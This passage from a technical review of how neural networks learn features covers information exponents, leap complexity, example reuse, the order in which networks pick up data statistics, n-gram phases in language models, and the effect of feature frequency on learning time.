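Ben Arous and colleagues proved that this many examples are enough, apart from logarithmic factors, and that substantially fewer are not. For k = 2, a small gap remains between the d ln d examples that are necessary and the d(ln d)² that are sufficient. The table omits constants and, for k of 3 or more, logarithms.

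| k | Example of f(z) | Examples needed | With d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z³ | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | z² | d ln d to d(ln d)² | 6,900 to 48,000 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | d² | 1 million |
| 4 | h₄ | d³ | 1 billion |

The loss curve looks like a plateau during the search. With k = 3 and d = 1,000, the overlap m starts at about 0.032. Ignoring noise, 1/m falls at a constant rate from 32 to 1, so halfway through the search m is only 0.06 and the loss has fallen by m³, or 0.02%. Once the overlap is large, learning the rest takes a number of examples proportional to d, whatever k is.

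In simulations with d = 3,000 and f = z³ − 3z, Ben Arous and colleagues gave each run 90 million examples, and SGD used almost all of them in the search. The overlap also followed a different path in each run. When they started w with an overlap of 0.5, runs of 1.5 million examples converged rapidly and followed nearly the same path as one another.

The unit's own activation function matters too. If the unit uses a function g that differs from f, each uⱼ² in the part of the loss that depends on m becomes the product of f's coefficient and g's. A target of h₂ + h₄ has an information exponent of 2, but if g has no h₂ component, the loss depends on m only through h₄, and the search takes about d³ examples. If g is a straight line, the loss for this target doesn't depend on m, so training never finds the direction.

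### Lower bounds for standard SGD

For k of 3 or more, this lower bound assumes a learning rate as low as the noise argument requires. At higher rates, the same proof gives a lower bound of only d^(k/2), which for k = 4 and d = 1,000 is a million instead of a billion. The proof also assumes that w is rescaled after every step, which ordinary training doesn't do.

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, removed both restrictions for two-layer networks with common activation functions, Gaussian inputs and bounded targets. They proved that when k is 2 or more, standard SGD needs about d^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors, at any learning rate up to about 1/√d. Their loss decreases as the product of output and target increases, and it is a common stand-in for squared error early in training.

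Barzilai and Shamir's proof compares SGD to a random walk. Each step adds a multiple of the current input x to a unit's weights. When the gradient carries almost no signal, these multiples are nearly random, so the weights spread evenly over all d directions and their overlap with the target's direction stays near d^(−1/2). Larger steps make the weight vector longer without turning it towards the target. The bound extends to deeper networks if the first layer has far fewer units than there are input coordinates, and if rare examples don't dominate the gradients. They consider the condition on gradients reasonable but don't prove it for deep networks.

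The information exponent alone does not determine the learning time. Barzilai and Shamir also studied the target sin(u·x), where u has length √d. Its information exponent is 1, but its linear coefficient shrinks exponentially as d grows. They proved that SGD makes almost no progress on this target for a number of steps exponential in d^(1/3).

A small coefficient can also matter at ordinary values of d. The function 0.01h₁ + h₃ has an information exponent of 1. But when d = 100, the overlap starts at about 0.1, where the h₃ term contributes 300 times as much to the slope of the loss as the linear term. The linear term contributes more at the start only if d exceeds 30,000. The exponent describes how learning time grows with d when the coefficients stay fixed, so it can be misleading at any one value of d.

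### Easy features as stepping stones

A target often contains several features, and learning one can make another easier to find. Compare two targets that depend on four unknown coordinates out of d, each +1 or −1:

- A = z₁z₂z₃z₄
- B = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

In A, the gradient for each relevant weight is proportional to the product of the other three, so all four have to grow together from tiny values. In B, the gradient for w₁ is about 1 from the start. The term z₁z₂ adds a gradient for w₂ that is proportional to w₁. That gradient is about 0.1 at first if d = 100, but it rises to about 1 once w₁ has grown. The term z₁z₂z₃ then does the same for w₃, and the last term for w₄.

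Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this effect with a quantity called the leap. They write the target as a sum of products and add the products one at a time. The leap is the largest number of new coordinates that any one product introduces, using the order that makes this number smallest. B has a leap of 1 and A has a leap of 4. The target z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ also has a leap of 4, because its last product introduces z₄, z₅, z₆ and z₇. Without the middle product, the leap would be 6.

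For Gaussian inputs, products of Hermite polynomials replace the plain products, and each new coordinate counts as many times as its degree. The leap of hₖ(z₁) is therefore k, the same as its information exponent. The target h₂(z₁) + h₂(z₂) + h₂(z₃) + h₃(z₁)h₈(z₃) has a leap of only 2, even though its last term has degree 11, because SGD can find z₁ and z₃ through the degree-2 terms.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online SGD takes about d^(L−1) steps to learn a target with leap L, or about d steps if L is 1. With d = 1,000, adding the three easier terms would cut the time for z₁z₂z₃z₄ from about a billion steps to about a thousand. Adding just one easier term can also save many steps. For a product of eight coordinates, adding the product of the first four to the target reduces the time from about d⁷ steps to about d³. With d = 100, that is a reduction from 10¹⁴ steps to a million.

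Lazy training can't use these stepping stones. Abbe and colleagues proved that any linear method, including regression with a fixed kernel, needs about d^D examples to learn a target of degree D. A and B both have degree 4, so each needs about 100 million examples when d = 100.

### The simulations

In their main simulation, Abbe and colleagues used d = 100 and the target z₁ + z₁⋯z₅ + z₁⋯z₉ + z₁⋯z₁₄, where z₁⋯z₅ is the product of the first five coordinates. The four terms add one, four, four and five new coordinates in turn. They trained both layers of a two-layer, 300-unit network at once, with a constant learning rate of 0.004. The network learned the products one after another, with plateaus in between, another example of saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The researchers put the times at roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, or 100, a million, a million and 100 million.

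All four products have the same variance and each accounts for a quarter of the initial loss, so their size can't explain the order in which the network learns them. But a run at a single value of d can't confirm the powers of d. The researchers also trained a five-layer network on a target with a leap of 3, at d = 50, 100, 200 and 400. The plateaus became more pronounced as d increased, which fits the theory.

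In five-layer networks trained on Gaussian inputs with d = 500, the loss got stuck on a plateau when the target was h₃(z₁), but not when it was h₁(z₁) + h₃(z₁). The added linear term let the network find the direction on which the cubic term depends.

After a network finds the right coordinates, it may still have to learn how to combine them. A two-layer network trained on Gaussian inputs with the target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ quickly picked out the three coordinates but then struggled to fit the products. A five-layer network fitted them sooner. The leap measures only the time to find the coordinates, so it can underestimate the full learning time.

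### What is proved and what is conjectured

The theory is most complete for a leap of 1. In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) studied very wide two-layer networks with inputs of +1 and −1. They proved that these networks can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to d only if the target has a leap of 1, which they called the merged-staircase property. They also proved that the networks can learn nearly every target with this property. The target z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has it, but z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ doesn't, because z₃z₄ adds two new coordinates at once.

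The exceptions involve symmetry. The three coordinates in z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂z₃ are interchangeable, so their weights grow equally and the hidden units respond only to their sum. SGD then needs many more steps to tell the coordinates apart, even though the leap is 1. Slightly different coefficients would remove the problem.

With Gaussian inputs, the leap can also depend on the choice of axes. The target z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ has a leap of 1 in its original coordinates. The same target equals √2a + (a² − b²)/2, where a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Here b appears only as a square, so the leap is 2. Rotating Gaussian inputs doesn't change their distribution, so Abbe and colleagues use the largest leap over all rotations.

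For larger leaps, their proof covers two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and a limited family of targets, mainly nested products like those in the simulation. It also assumes a modified training procedure that trains the first layer before the second and limits the size of the weights. With a fixed learning rate, the proof gives the total training time but doesn't show that smaller leaps have shorter plateaus. The general rule for ordinary training is still a conjecture. Barzilai and Shamir's lower bound doesn't settle it, because the information exponent describes only how hard it is to find the first direction from a random start.

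### Using an example twice

All these step counts assume that SGD uses each example once, in which case an ordinary gradient step involves the label y only as a multiplier. If SGD could use y² or y³ instead, some hard targets would become easy. For example, y = z³ − 3z has no linear correlation with z, but E[y³z] = 324, so y³ has an information exponent of 1. The generative exponent of a target is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of its label can produce, which is 1 in this example.

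Two steps on the same example carry out such a transformation automatically. The first step adds ηyσ′(w·x)x to the weights. This changes w·x by ηyσ′(w·x)|x|², where |x|² is about d. The update in the second step is therefore proportional to

y σ′(w·x + ηd·yσ′(w·x)) x.

The label now appears inside σ′ as well, and expanding σ′ gives terms in y², y³ and higher powers.

In *Repetita Iuvant*, Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) proved that a polynomial that depends on only one direction of the input has a generative exponent of at most 2, and of 1 unless the polynomial is even. Their two-step version of SGD finds the direction within about d(ln d)² examples. For h₄ with d = 1,000, that is about 48,000 examples instead of a billion.

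*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) proved that a similar method also reaches a low test error, with the numbers of steps and examples both growing only slightly faster than d. This result disproved an earlier conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that training on reused data would need about d^(L/2) examples, but it doesn't contradict Barzilai and Shamir's bound, which applies to fresh examples.

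The proofs use modified training procedures, but reusing examples in ordinary gradient descent appears to have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues trained a network of 1,024 ReLU units on h₃ for 16,384 steps of gradient descent on a fixed set of examples. It reached a low test error when the number of examples was roughly proportional to d. Online SGD did not find the direction even with on the order of d² examples.

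Reuse does not help with the product of four signs. When y can only be +1 or −1, y² is always 1 and y³ is y, so every function of y has the form a + by, and no transformation of y can lower the information exponent. The same is true of any target that takes only two values, including the labels in two-way classification.

With Gaussian coordinates, Arnaboldi and colleagues' two-step SGD quickly learned the directions in z₁z₂z₃, because the square of this product correlates with z₁² − 1. It couldn't quickly learn those in the sign of z₁z₂z₃, which discards the size of the product. Adding h₂(z₁) to the sign made the directions quick to learn by revealing z₁. Adding h₄(z₁) also worked, although h₄ is too hard to learn to help find the other directions when SGD uses each example once.

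### How large the steps must be

Reusing examples helps only if the steps are large enough. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) analyses a variant of SGD that updates the output weight first and then the hidden weights, using the same example for both. This adds a term in y² to the hidden-weight update, and the term is proportional to η, the learning rate of the output weight. For the target h₃, the method needs about d² examples if η is below d^(−1/2), and about d/η² if η is between d^(−1/2) and 1.

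With d = 1,000, the number of examples needed is a million at any η up to about 0.03, 100,000 at η = 0.1, and about 1,000 at η = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. In a simulation with d = 50, the number also stayed level and then fell as 1/η². Raising the learning rate of plain online SGD does not have this effect, because its updates contain no y² term to amplify.

The result also suggests why reusing examples may not be enough for gradient flow. Gradient flow on a fixed dataset reuses every example continuously, yet Tsiolis and colleagues note that its best known guarantees still depend on the information exponent. With infinitely small steps, the extra terms may be too weak to help.

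Smoothing the loss by averaging it over nearby settings of the weights gives a more modest improvement. Lee and colleagues report an earlier result that smoothing reduces the number of examples needed from d^(k−1) to d^(k/2), which still depends on the information exponent. For k = 4 and d = 1,000, that is a million examples instead of a billion.

### From isotropic inputs to real data

The theory so far assumes isotropic inputs, which vary equally in every direction. In real data, structure in the inputs can provide stepping stones even when the target provides none. *Sliding Down the Stairs* (Bardone and Goldt, 2024) studied a network that had to distinguish pure Gaussian noise from structured inputs. The structured inputs had extra variance along one direction, u. Along another direction, v, their values clustered around two points but had the same variance as the noise, so v could not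 be detected from averages and variances. A single unit needs about d(ln d)² examples to find u alone and about d³ to find v alone.

In their simulation with d = 128, a two-layer network began to learn v only after about a million steps. When the researchers linked the two directions, so that inputs on the positive side of u were also on the positive side of v, the network began to learn v after about 10,000 steps.

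The equations for a single unit explain the change. Let a and b be the unit's overlaps with u and v. While both are small, b grows at a rate of roughly

pa + qb³,

where q is a positive constant and p is positive only if positions along u and v are correlated. Without that correlation, b has to grow through its own cube, like the overlap for a feature with an information exponent of 4. With it, b starts to grow as soon as a does. Merely tilting u towards v does not speed up learning in this way.

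Bardone and Goldt also trained the same kind of network on small colour photographs. It learned averages, variances and more complex statistics in a smooth progression without plateaus, much as it did in the linked version of the artificial task. The similarity makes their explanation plausible, but other properties of photographs could also prevent plateaus.

A small change to a function can also lower a high information exponent. An exponent of 3 or more requires all linear and quadratic correlations to be exactly zero, so changing z³ − 3z to z³ − 2.9z lowers the exponent from 3 to 1. Barzilai and Shamir note that most functions have an exponent of at most 2, although some natural-looking ones, such as z² exp(−z²), have an exponent of 4. Real data will usually have some weak low-order correlation, and the example of 0.01h₁ + h₃ suggests that the strength of that correlation then matters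 more than the exponent.

Counting coordinates can also make a feature seem harder to learn than it is. Images have thousands of pixels but vary mostly along far fewer directions. If a feature depended only on the 20 directions with the most variance, and the network could ignore the rest, a search that takes d³ examples in d dimensions would take about 8,000. These assumptions are favourable, and the reduction would not apply to a feature that depends on low-variance directions.

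The results for isotropic inputs apply more directly to logic and arithmetic, where inputs can be independent and cancellations exact. If the label is the parity of several bits, no smaller group of those bits predicts it, and reusing examples doesn't lower the parity's exponent. Adding easier terms to the target can still help, as it did for z₁z₂z₃z₄.

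## Means, covariances and higher-order statistics: the order seen in trained networks

Step counts based on the information exponent apply to target functions that theorists design. Nobody can write down the function that turns a photograph into a label, so researchers who study real data sort features by the input statistics that reveal them: averages, then correlations between pairs of values, then correlations among larger groups. Image and language networks seem to use these statistics in roughly that order. It is harder to tell whether the order comes from the way networks learn or from the data.

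### Statistics of different orders

The mean of a set of images is the average value of each pixel. The covariance of two pixels is the product of their deviations from their means, averaged over the images. The third-order cumulant is the same average with three pixels instead of two. From the fourth order on, a cumulant also subtracts the contribution of the covariances. For example, a Gaussian variable z with mean zero and variance one has E[z⁴] = 3, so its fourth-order cumulant is E[z⁴] − 3 = 0. All cumulants of a Gaussian above the second order are zero, so its mean and covariance fully determine it.

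Two classes can have the same mean and covariance and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose each input is a single number x. In class A, x is −0.5 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2. Class B has the same probabilities with the signs reversed, so x is 0.5 or −2. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, but the third-order cumulant is 1.5 in A and −1.5 in B. A classifier that used only the means and variances could do no better than guess. But the rule "negative numbers belong to A" is right 80% of the time, so a very simple function can depend on a third-order statistic.

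### The hypothesis and a one-unit derivation

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt proposed in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2023) that networks trained by SGD tell classes apart first by their means, then by their covariances and only later by higher-order statistics. They called this the distributional simplicity bias.

They derived the order for a single sigmoid unit, σ(w·x), that learns to separate two classes. The gradient expands in powers of w·x, and while the weights are small, the lowest-order term dominates and pushes w along m, the difference between the class means. The next term brings in the covariances. With only these two terms, w would settle at a multiple of Σ⁻¹m, where Σ is the covariance within the classes. This solution, called Fisher's linear discriminant, gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within each class.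 Fourth-order cumulants enter two terms later.

Suppose two classes are Gaussian with means (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and within each class the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 4. A linear classifier that uses only the means gives both coordinates equal weight and classifies 81% of inputs correctly. Fisher's discriminant, which also uses the variances, gives the first coordinate four times the weight of the second and classifies 87% correctly.

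Refinetti and colleagues trained such a unit on two classes shaped like rectangles, and its weights moved through these stages in the predicted order. Its decision boundary was a straight line throughout, so the unit used increasingly complex statistics without computing an increasingly complex function. The hypothesis therefore differs from the claim that networks learn simple functions first.

### What a linear classifier explains

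In an earlier experiment on simple functions, *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could explain. They used four binary classification tasks, such as telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9.

The researchers compared the network with the linear classifier using mutual information, which measures how much one variable helps to predict another. Accuracies alone would not have been enough, because two classifiers that each label 60% of the images correctly might both be right on only 20% of them. The researchers calculated how much the network's answers helped to predict the labels, then subtracted how much those answers still helped once the linear classifier's answers were known. The difference is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains.

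When the network first matched the linear classifier's success rate, the linear classifier explained 74% to 80% of the network's performance. A random classifier with the same success rate explained 2% to 52%. The gap was smallest for the digits, at 79% against 52%. As training continued, the network kept what it shared with the linear classifier and added to it. Shallow image networks with two, four or six layers explained 68% to 72% of an 18-layer network's performance at the corresponding points, compared with 20% to 40% for random classifiers. The stages overlapped more in this case.

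These results don't identify which statistics the networks used, because a linear classifier can depend on covariances, as Fisher's does, or on a third-order cumulant, as the rule for classes A and B does. They also don't show that the early network is itself linear. In one of the researchers' examples, the network agreed with a linear classifier on the data but had a very irregular decision boundary elsewhere.

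### Training on copies of the data

To test the role of these statistics directly, Refinetti and colleagues built copies of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each class, they drew artificial images from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real images. Gaussian copies of classes A and B above would be identical, so a network trained on them could not learn to tell the two classes apart. They also made more faithful copies with two kinds of image generator. They trained the same network on each set from the same starting weights and tested it on real photographs.

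For about 50 steps, the network trained on Gaussian copies was as accurate as one trained on the photographs. The match lasted about 1,000 steps for copies from the weaker generator and 2,000 for copies from the better one. Fifty steps in batches of 128 cover only 6,400 images, so networks start to benefit from higher-order statistics well before the end of the first pass through the data.

Four other designs showed the same pattern, including a vision transformer, which uses attention instead of convolutions. A network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, showed it too. Its starting weights were large and strongly correlated, so small random weights can't fully explain the order.

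The experiment gives better evidence that networks learn means and covariances before other statistics than that they learn the rest in strict order, third before fourth and so on. No distribution has nonzero cumulants up to the third or fourth order and zeros beyond, so researchers can't build a copy of the data that stops at either order. The generators' images probably also had the wrong third- and fourth-order cumulants, yet training on them worked as well as training on photographs long after training on the Gaussian copies had begun to give worse results. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only part of each cumulant matters at that stage.

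### Editing and deleting statistics

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained networks on real images and tested them on altered ones, because equal accuracy after training on a copy doesn't show which statistics a network trained on real images uses. They reasoned that if a network uses only low-order statistics, giving an image the low-order statistics of another class should change the network's answer to that class, and deleting the higher-order statistics shouldn't reduce its accuracy.

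For the first test, they moved each image as little as possible while matching the target class's mean and covariance. For a single pixel, the formula is

x′ = μ_B + (σ_B/σ_A)(x − μ_A),

where μ and σ are the pixel's mean and standard deviation in each class. If they are 100 and 20 in class A and 150 and 40 in class B, a value of 110 becomes 170. One network gave the target class's label to more than 40% of such images after about 1,000 steps, when guessing would give 10%. Edits that matched only the distribution of each separate pixel had their largest effect sooner, at about 500 steps. Training ran for 65,536 steps, and both effects faded well before the end.

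These edits can also change higher-order statistics. Doubling a pixel's spread, for example, multiplies its third-order cumulant by eight, although the new value doesn't match the target class's.

For the second test, Belrose and colleagues generated images that had the same low-order statistics as real ones but were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked earlier and lower on images that matched only the statistics of individual pixels than on images that also matched covariances. Later in training, accuracy often fell below chance. It hardly fell for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, probably because means and covariances are enough to generate fairly realistic examples of them.

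Good performance on a copy is weak evidence by itself, because a network that used both colour and shape could still sort shapeless patches by colour. But such a network would do worse on the patches than on real images, where shape also helps. Early in training on some datasets, networks did better on images with independently drawn pixels than on real ones, so whatever the copies lacked was not yet helping. Together with the edits, this is the best evidence that image networks rely on low-order statistics early in training.

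Diffusion models go through a similar transition. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained a network to remove noise from CIFAR-10 photographs. For about 1,000 steps, its loss was the same on photographs as on Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance. After that, its loss was lower on the photographs. The task has no classes, so the order doesn't depend on learning to classify.

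### Word sequences in language models

For text, the low-order statistics are the frequencies of short n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. A unigram is a single token and a bigram is a pair. Belrose and colleagues proved that n-gram frequencies are moments, the averages of products from which cumulants are calculated. For example, each token can be represented as a list of zeros with a single 1 at its place in the vocabulary. The entry for "the" at one position times the entry for "cat" at the next is 1 where the text reads "the cat" and 0 everywhere else, so the average of this product is the frequency of that bigram.

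They tested Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), on text generated from unigram or bigram frequencies alone. The loss reached its low point on unigram text first and then on bigram text, both between steps 64 and 256. It then rose until about step 1,000 and, in the larger models, fell again.

The later fall probably has a different cause. By then, the models could infer the statistics of unfamiliar text from earlier in the same sequence, an ability called in-context learning. The largest model's predictions began to improve over the course of a sequence by step 1,000 for unigram text and after step 8,000 for bigram text. A low loss on bigram text late in training therefore doesn't mean that the model predicts ordinary sentences from bigrams.

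*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) avoided this problem by using natural sentences. It compared the probabilities that models gave to words with the words' n-gram probabilities at more than 1,400 checkpoints. The correlation peaked first for unigrams, then for bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, especially in larger models.

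On ordinary text from outside the training data, three predictors (word frequency, five-word probability and similarity in meaning to the context) explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions at the unigram peak. In the largest models, that share later fell to about half. Even then, the models gave common words more probability than the five-word sequences justified. These are correlations, and a model could match n-gram probabilities by some means other than learning n-grams.

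A model may still retain bigram statistics after its predictions move away from them. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for small sets of weights that reproduce bigram predictions when all other weights, except those that encode and decode tokens, are set to zero. In models of every size they tested, up to a billion parameters, about ten million weights were enough to match bigram predictions with a correlation above 0.95. Removing these weights from a fully trained model drastically worsened its predictions.

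In the billion-parameter Pythia model, the subnetworks matched bigrams best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the whole model's predictions had come closest to bigrams. The estimated learning time of bigrams therefore depends on whether researchers measure the output or search the weights. The search itself also accounts for some of the match, since it can find bigram subnetworks in models with random weights, especially when given trained token embeddings. The correlations were lower in those models, so training also contributes to the match.

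### Interactions among few words and many

N-grams cover only neighbouring words. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) studies interactions between words anywhere in a passage. A model with two-word interactions scores a passage by adding up a number for each pair of words, and a model with three-word interactions also adds a number for each triple. Ordering models by how many words interact is different from ordering statistics by cumulant, because interactions between pairs can produce correlations among larger groups.

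Rende and colleagues made copies of a collection of simple stories by training attention models in which the number of layers limits how many words can interact. The first layer adds up the effects of single words on a missing word. Each further layer squares its input, which doubles the number of words that can act together. With n layers, interactions can involve up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 words, counting the missing one. Models with two, four and six layers gave copies limited to interactions among up to 3, 9 and 33 words.

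They then trained an ordinary transformer to fill in missing words in the real stories and tested it on the copies. Its loss was the same on all of them until about step 6,000. It improved little after step 10,000 on the three-word copy and after step 30,000 on the nine-word copy, but was still improving at step 100,000 on the 33-word copy. A small model that predicted the next word went through the same sequence much faster, and its loss on the low-order copies levelled off within 500 steps.

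The copies may retain traces of the original text, because the researchers made them by starting from real stories and repeatedly replacing words. Such traces would add higher-order structure to the three-word copy, which should make the curves more alike. They are therefore unlikely to have caused the differences between the curves.

In a separate test, Rende and colleagues generated sequences whose tokens interacted only in groups of four. A three-layer attention model still went through two plateaus before it learned the full structure. Its loss matched the best a model of pairs could achieve on the first plateau, and the best a model of triples could achieve on the second. Interactions among four tokens can therefore affect lower-order statistics, and the network learned those statistics first.

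### Does the order come from the learner or the data?

Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks merely favour common patterns, but this is hard to test on text because a three-word sequence can't be more common than the pairs it contains. Pythia trains on about two million tokens per step, so after 1,000 steps it has trained on about two billion. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that is an average of 200,000 occurrences per word, 20 per possible pair and 0.002 per possible triple. Even a program that only counted words would have good estimates of how often single words occur long before it had them for triples.

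Michaelov and colleagues trained transformers and two quite different architectures on the same text in the same order, and all three went through the same phases. They conclude that the task of predicting the next word may be the decisive factor. The comparison shows that the order of learning doesn't depend on the architecture, but it doesn't show that the order comes from the data alone, because all the models learned by gradient descent.

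The earlier example of random signs shows that networks don't learn some features faster only because they are more common. Both x₁ and the product x₁x₂x₃x₄ are +1 in half the examples. The class means differ when the label is x₁, but when it is the product, the classes have the same means and covariances and differ only in a fourth-order statistic. With 100 signs, online SGD needs about 10,000 times as many steps to learn the product as to learn x₁. A particular setting of four signs is only eight times rarer than a particular value of one sign, far too little to explain that gap. So gradient descent favours low-order statistics, at least on inputs like these.

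The data can still greatly change the size of the gap. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* varies the amplitudes (strengths) of the waves that make up an image separately from their phases. If an image's statistics are the same everywhere, the amplitudes determine the covariances, and the phases affect only higher-order statistics. The researchers trained networks to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace. When they set every amplitude to one, so that only the phases distinguished the textures, the networks took much longer to start learning. Learning started much sooner when they instead gave both textures the amplitudes of cotton, although only the phases differed in that case too.

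Natural amplitudes therefore speed up the learning of higher-order statistics even when they carry no information about the class. Networks trained on ImageNet and on another set of photographs behaved the same way. In natural images, a few slowly varying waves have most of the variance, which amplifies any signal in their phases. For a single unit and images of N pixels, the researchers proved that learning from phases takes about N³ examples if all waves are equally strong. They conjecture that it takes only slightly more than N if the informative wave is among the strong ones. Ignoring constants, a patch of 16 by 16 pixels would take about 17 million examples in the first case and slightly more than 256 in the second.

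Bardone and colleagues proved that correlation between directions, which speeds up learning in *Sliding Down the Stairs*, also helps a simple denoising network. The network needs at least about d³ examples to find a fourth-order direction, but only about d if that direction is correlated with a high-variance one. Gradient descent gives low-order statistics a head start, but its size can vary by orders of magnitude depending on the data.

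### How this differs from spectral bias

Spectral bias concerns how quickly a function varies, whereas the distributional order depends on which statistics of the inputs distinguish the classes. The rule "negative numbers belong to A" changes its answer only once along the number line, but it separates the classes only because they differ in a third-order statistic. Doubling every pixel value halves the frequency of the function the network has to learn, but a difference between class covariances remains second-order. Frequency also requires a notion of distance between inputs, whereas n-gram order can be defined without a distance between words.

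Learning low-order statistics first and learning slowly varying functions first often coincide in practice. When class means differ, a linear function of the input helps to separate the classes, and linear functions vary slowly. Higher-order differences often, though not always, require functions that bend several times. An experiment on natural images that finds that networks learn low-order statistics first is therefore usually compatible with spectral bias too.

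### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers can follow many features through the training of a single language model by describing its internal activity or weights as combinations of a few directions from a learned dictionary. If they fit a new dictionary at each checkpoint, they can't reliably match its features to those of the previous one. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) and *Learning to Read Out* (2026) instead fit one dictionary to several checkpoints at once, so that each feature keeps its identity while its strength changes.

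In *Learning to Read Out*, the shape of a feature's strength curve is meaningful but its height is not. Researchers could therefore compare when two features reach half their own peak strength, but not which feature is stronger. They could then test whether this timing depends more on the length of the word sequences a feature responds to or on how common those sequences are.

Such a study would still be correlational, because longer sequences are rarer. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that the strongest evidence would come from deliberately changing the training data, which researchers seldom do at realistic scale because it is expensive. A cheap, small version could compare two tasks. In the first, a single symbol drawn from 100 determines which of ten answers is correct. In the second, two symbols, each drawn from ten, determine the answer through a ten-by-ten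 table in which every answer appears once in each row and column. Both tasks have 100 equally common rules, but in the second, neither symbol alone helps to predict the answer.

If only frequency mattered, a network would learn both tasks at the same speed. If it learned the single-symbol task faster, researchers could show it the two-symbol examples more often until the learning times matched. This would measure how much extra frequency makes up for a higher order. The same network could receive all three symbols and give the two answers through separate outputs, so that differences in architecture wouldn't affect the result.

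Another experiment could use data for which the distributional hypothesis and the kernel eigenvalues give opposite orders. Suppose two classes differ slightly in their means along a direction with variance 0.01, and slightly in their variances along a direction with variance 0.5. With the coefficients used earlier, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.5, the eigenvalues are about 0.01 for the difference in means and 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125 for the difference in variances. Based on these eigenvalues, a lazy network would learn the difference in variances about 12 times faster, whereas the distributional hypothesis predicts that it uses the difference in means first.

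## Frequency: common features before rare ones

A feature can be simple and closely tied to the target but still slow to learn because few examples contain it. Frequency alone can't explain why networks learn a single sign so much sooner than a product of four signs, but it has a separate effect that appears even in a model with one weight.

### The 1/p law

Suppose an input x is 1 in a fraction p of examples and 0 in the rest, and the target is a when x is 1 and 0 otherwise. The model predicts wx. When x is 0, the prediction doesn't depend on w, so the example adds nothing to the gradient. Each example with the feature adds w − a, so the average gradient is p(w − a), and gradient flow gives

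d(w − a)/dt = −p(w − a).

This is the linear regression law with p in place of the eigenvalue, so the error reaches 1% of its initial value at t = 4.6/p. For a feature in 10% of examples, t is 46, and for one in 0.1% it is 4,600. Basri and colleagues found that a wave takes longer to learn where the data are sparse, which is another case of this law.

A two-layer network with small starting weights also follows the 1/p law. If a = 1, the correlation strength is E[xy] = p, and the learned share u grows at the rate 2pu(1 − u). Starting from 0.001, u reaches one half at t = 3.45/p, or about 35 and 3,450 for the same two frequencies. The square-root law for two-layer networks doesn't apply here because it holds for targets of equal variance. A rare feature that changes the target by an ordinary amount adds little variance, which multiplies the learning time by a further 1/√p.

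Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the 1/p law also holds for this loss, in a one-layer model with K classes whose average inputs are perpendicular to each other. Without noise, the model learns a class of frequency p in about (ln K)/p time. With 1,000 classes, the exact formula shows that the model first gives the right class a probability of one half at time 7.9/p. If inputs within a class vary by an amount σ, the proof covers only times up to about 1/σ, so it gives no guarantee for classes too rare to be learned by then.

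### Rare and strong, or common and weak

If a feature appears in a fraction p of examples and has size m when present, the gradient becomes proportional to pm². A feature of size 10 in 0.1% of examples and a feature of size 1 in 10% of them both have pm² = 0.1, so a one-layer model learns them equally fast under gradient flow. A two-layer network learns the common feature faster because its speed depends on the correlation strength, pma. If a = 1, this is 0.01 for the rare feature and 0.1 for the common one. Starting from a learned share of 0.001, the network takes about 345 units of time to learn half of the rare feature and about 35 to learn half of the common one.

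SGD learns the two features differently even in the one-layer model. Suppose each step uses one example and the learning rate is 0.005. Each appearance of the common feature removes 0.5% of its remaining error, while each appearance of the rare one removes half. After 2,000 steps, the common feature has appeared about 200 times, and its error is close to 37% of its initial value in every run. The rare feature's error also averages 37% across runs, but the feature has appeared only about twice on average, and in 14% of runs it hasn't appeared at all. SGD therefore learns rare, strong features in a few jumps at unpredictable times.

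The large updates also limit the learning rate. Above 0.02, each update from an example with the rare feature overshoots so far that the feature's error grows. Gradient descent on the full dataset, which averages over all examples before each step, would be stable at rates up to 20.

### Word frequencies and Adam

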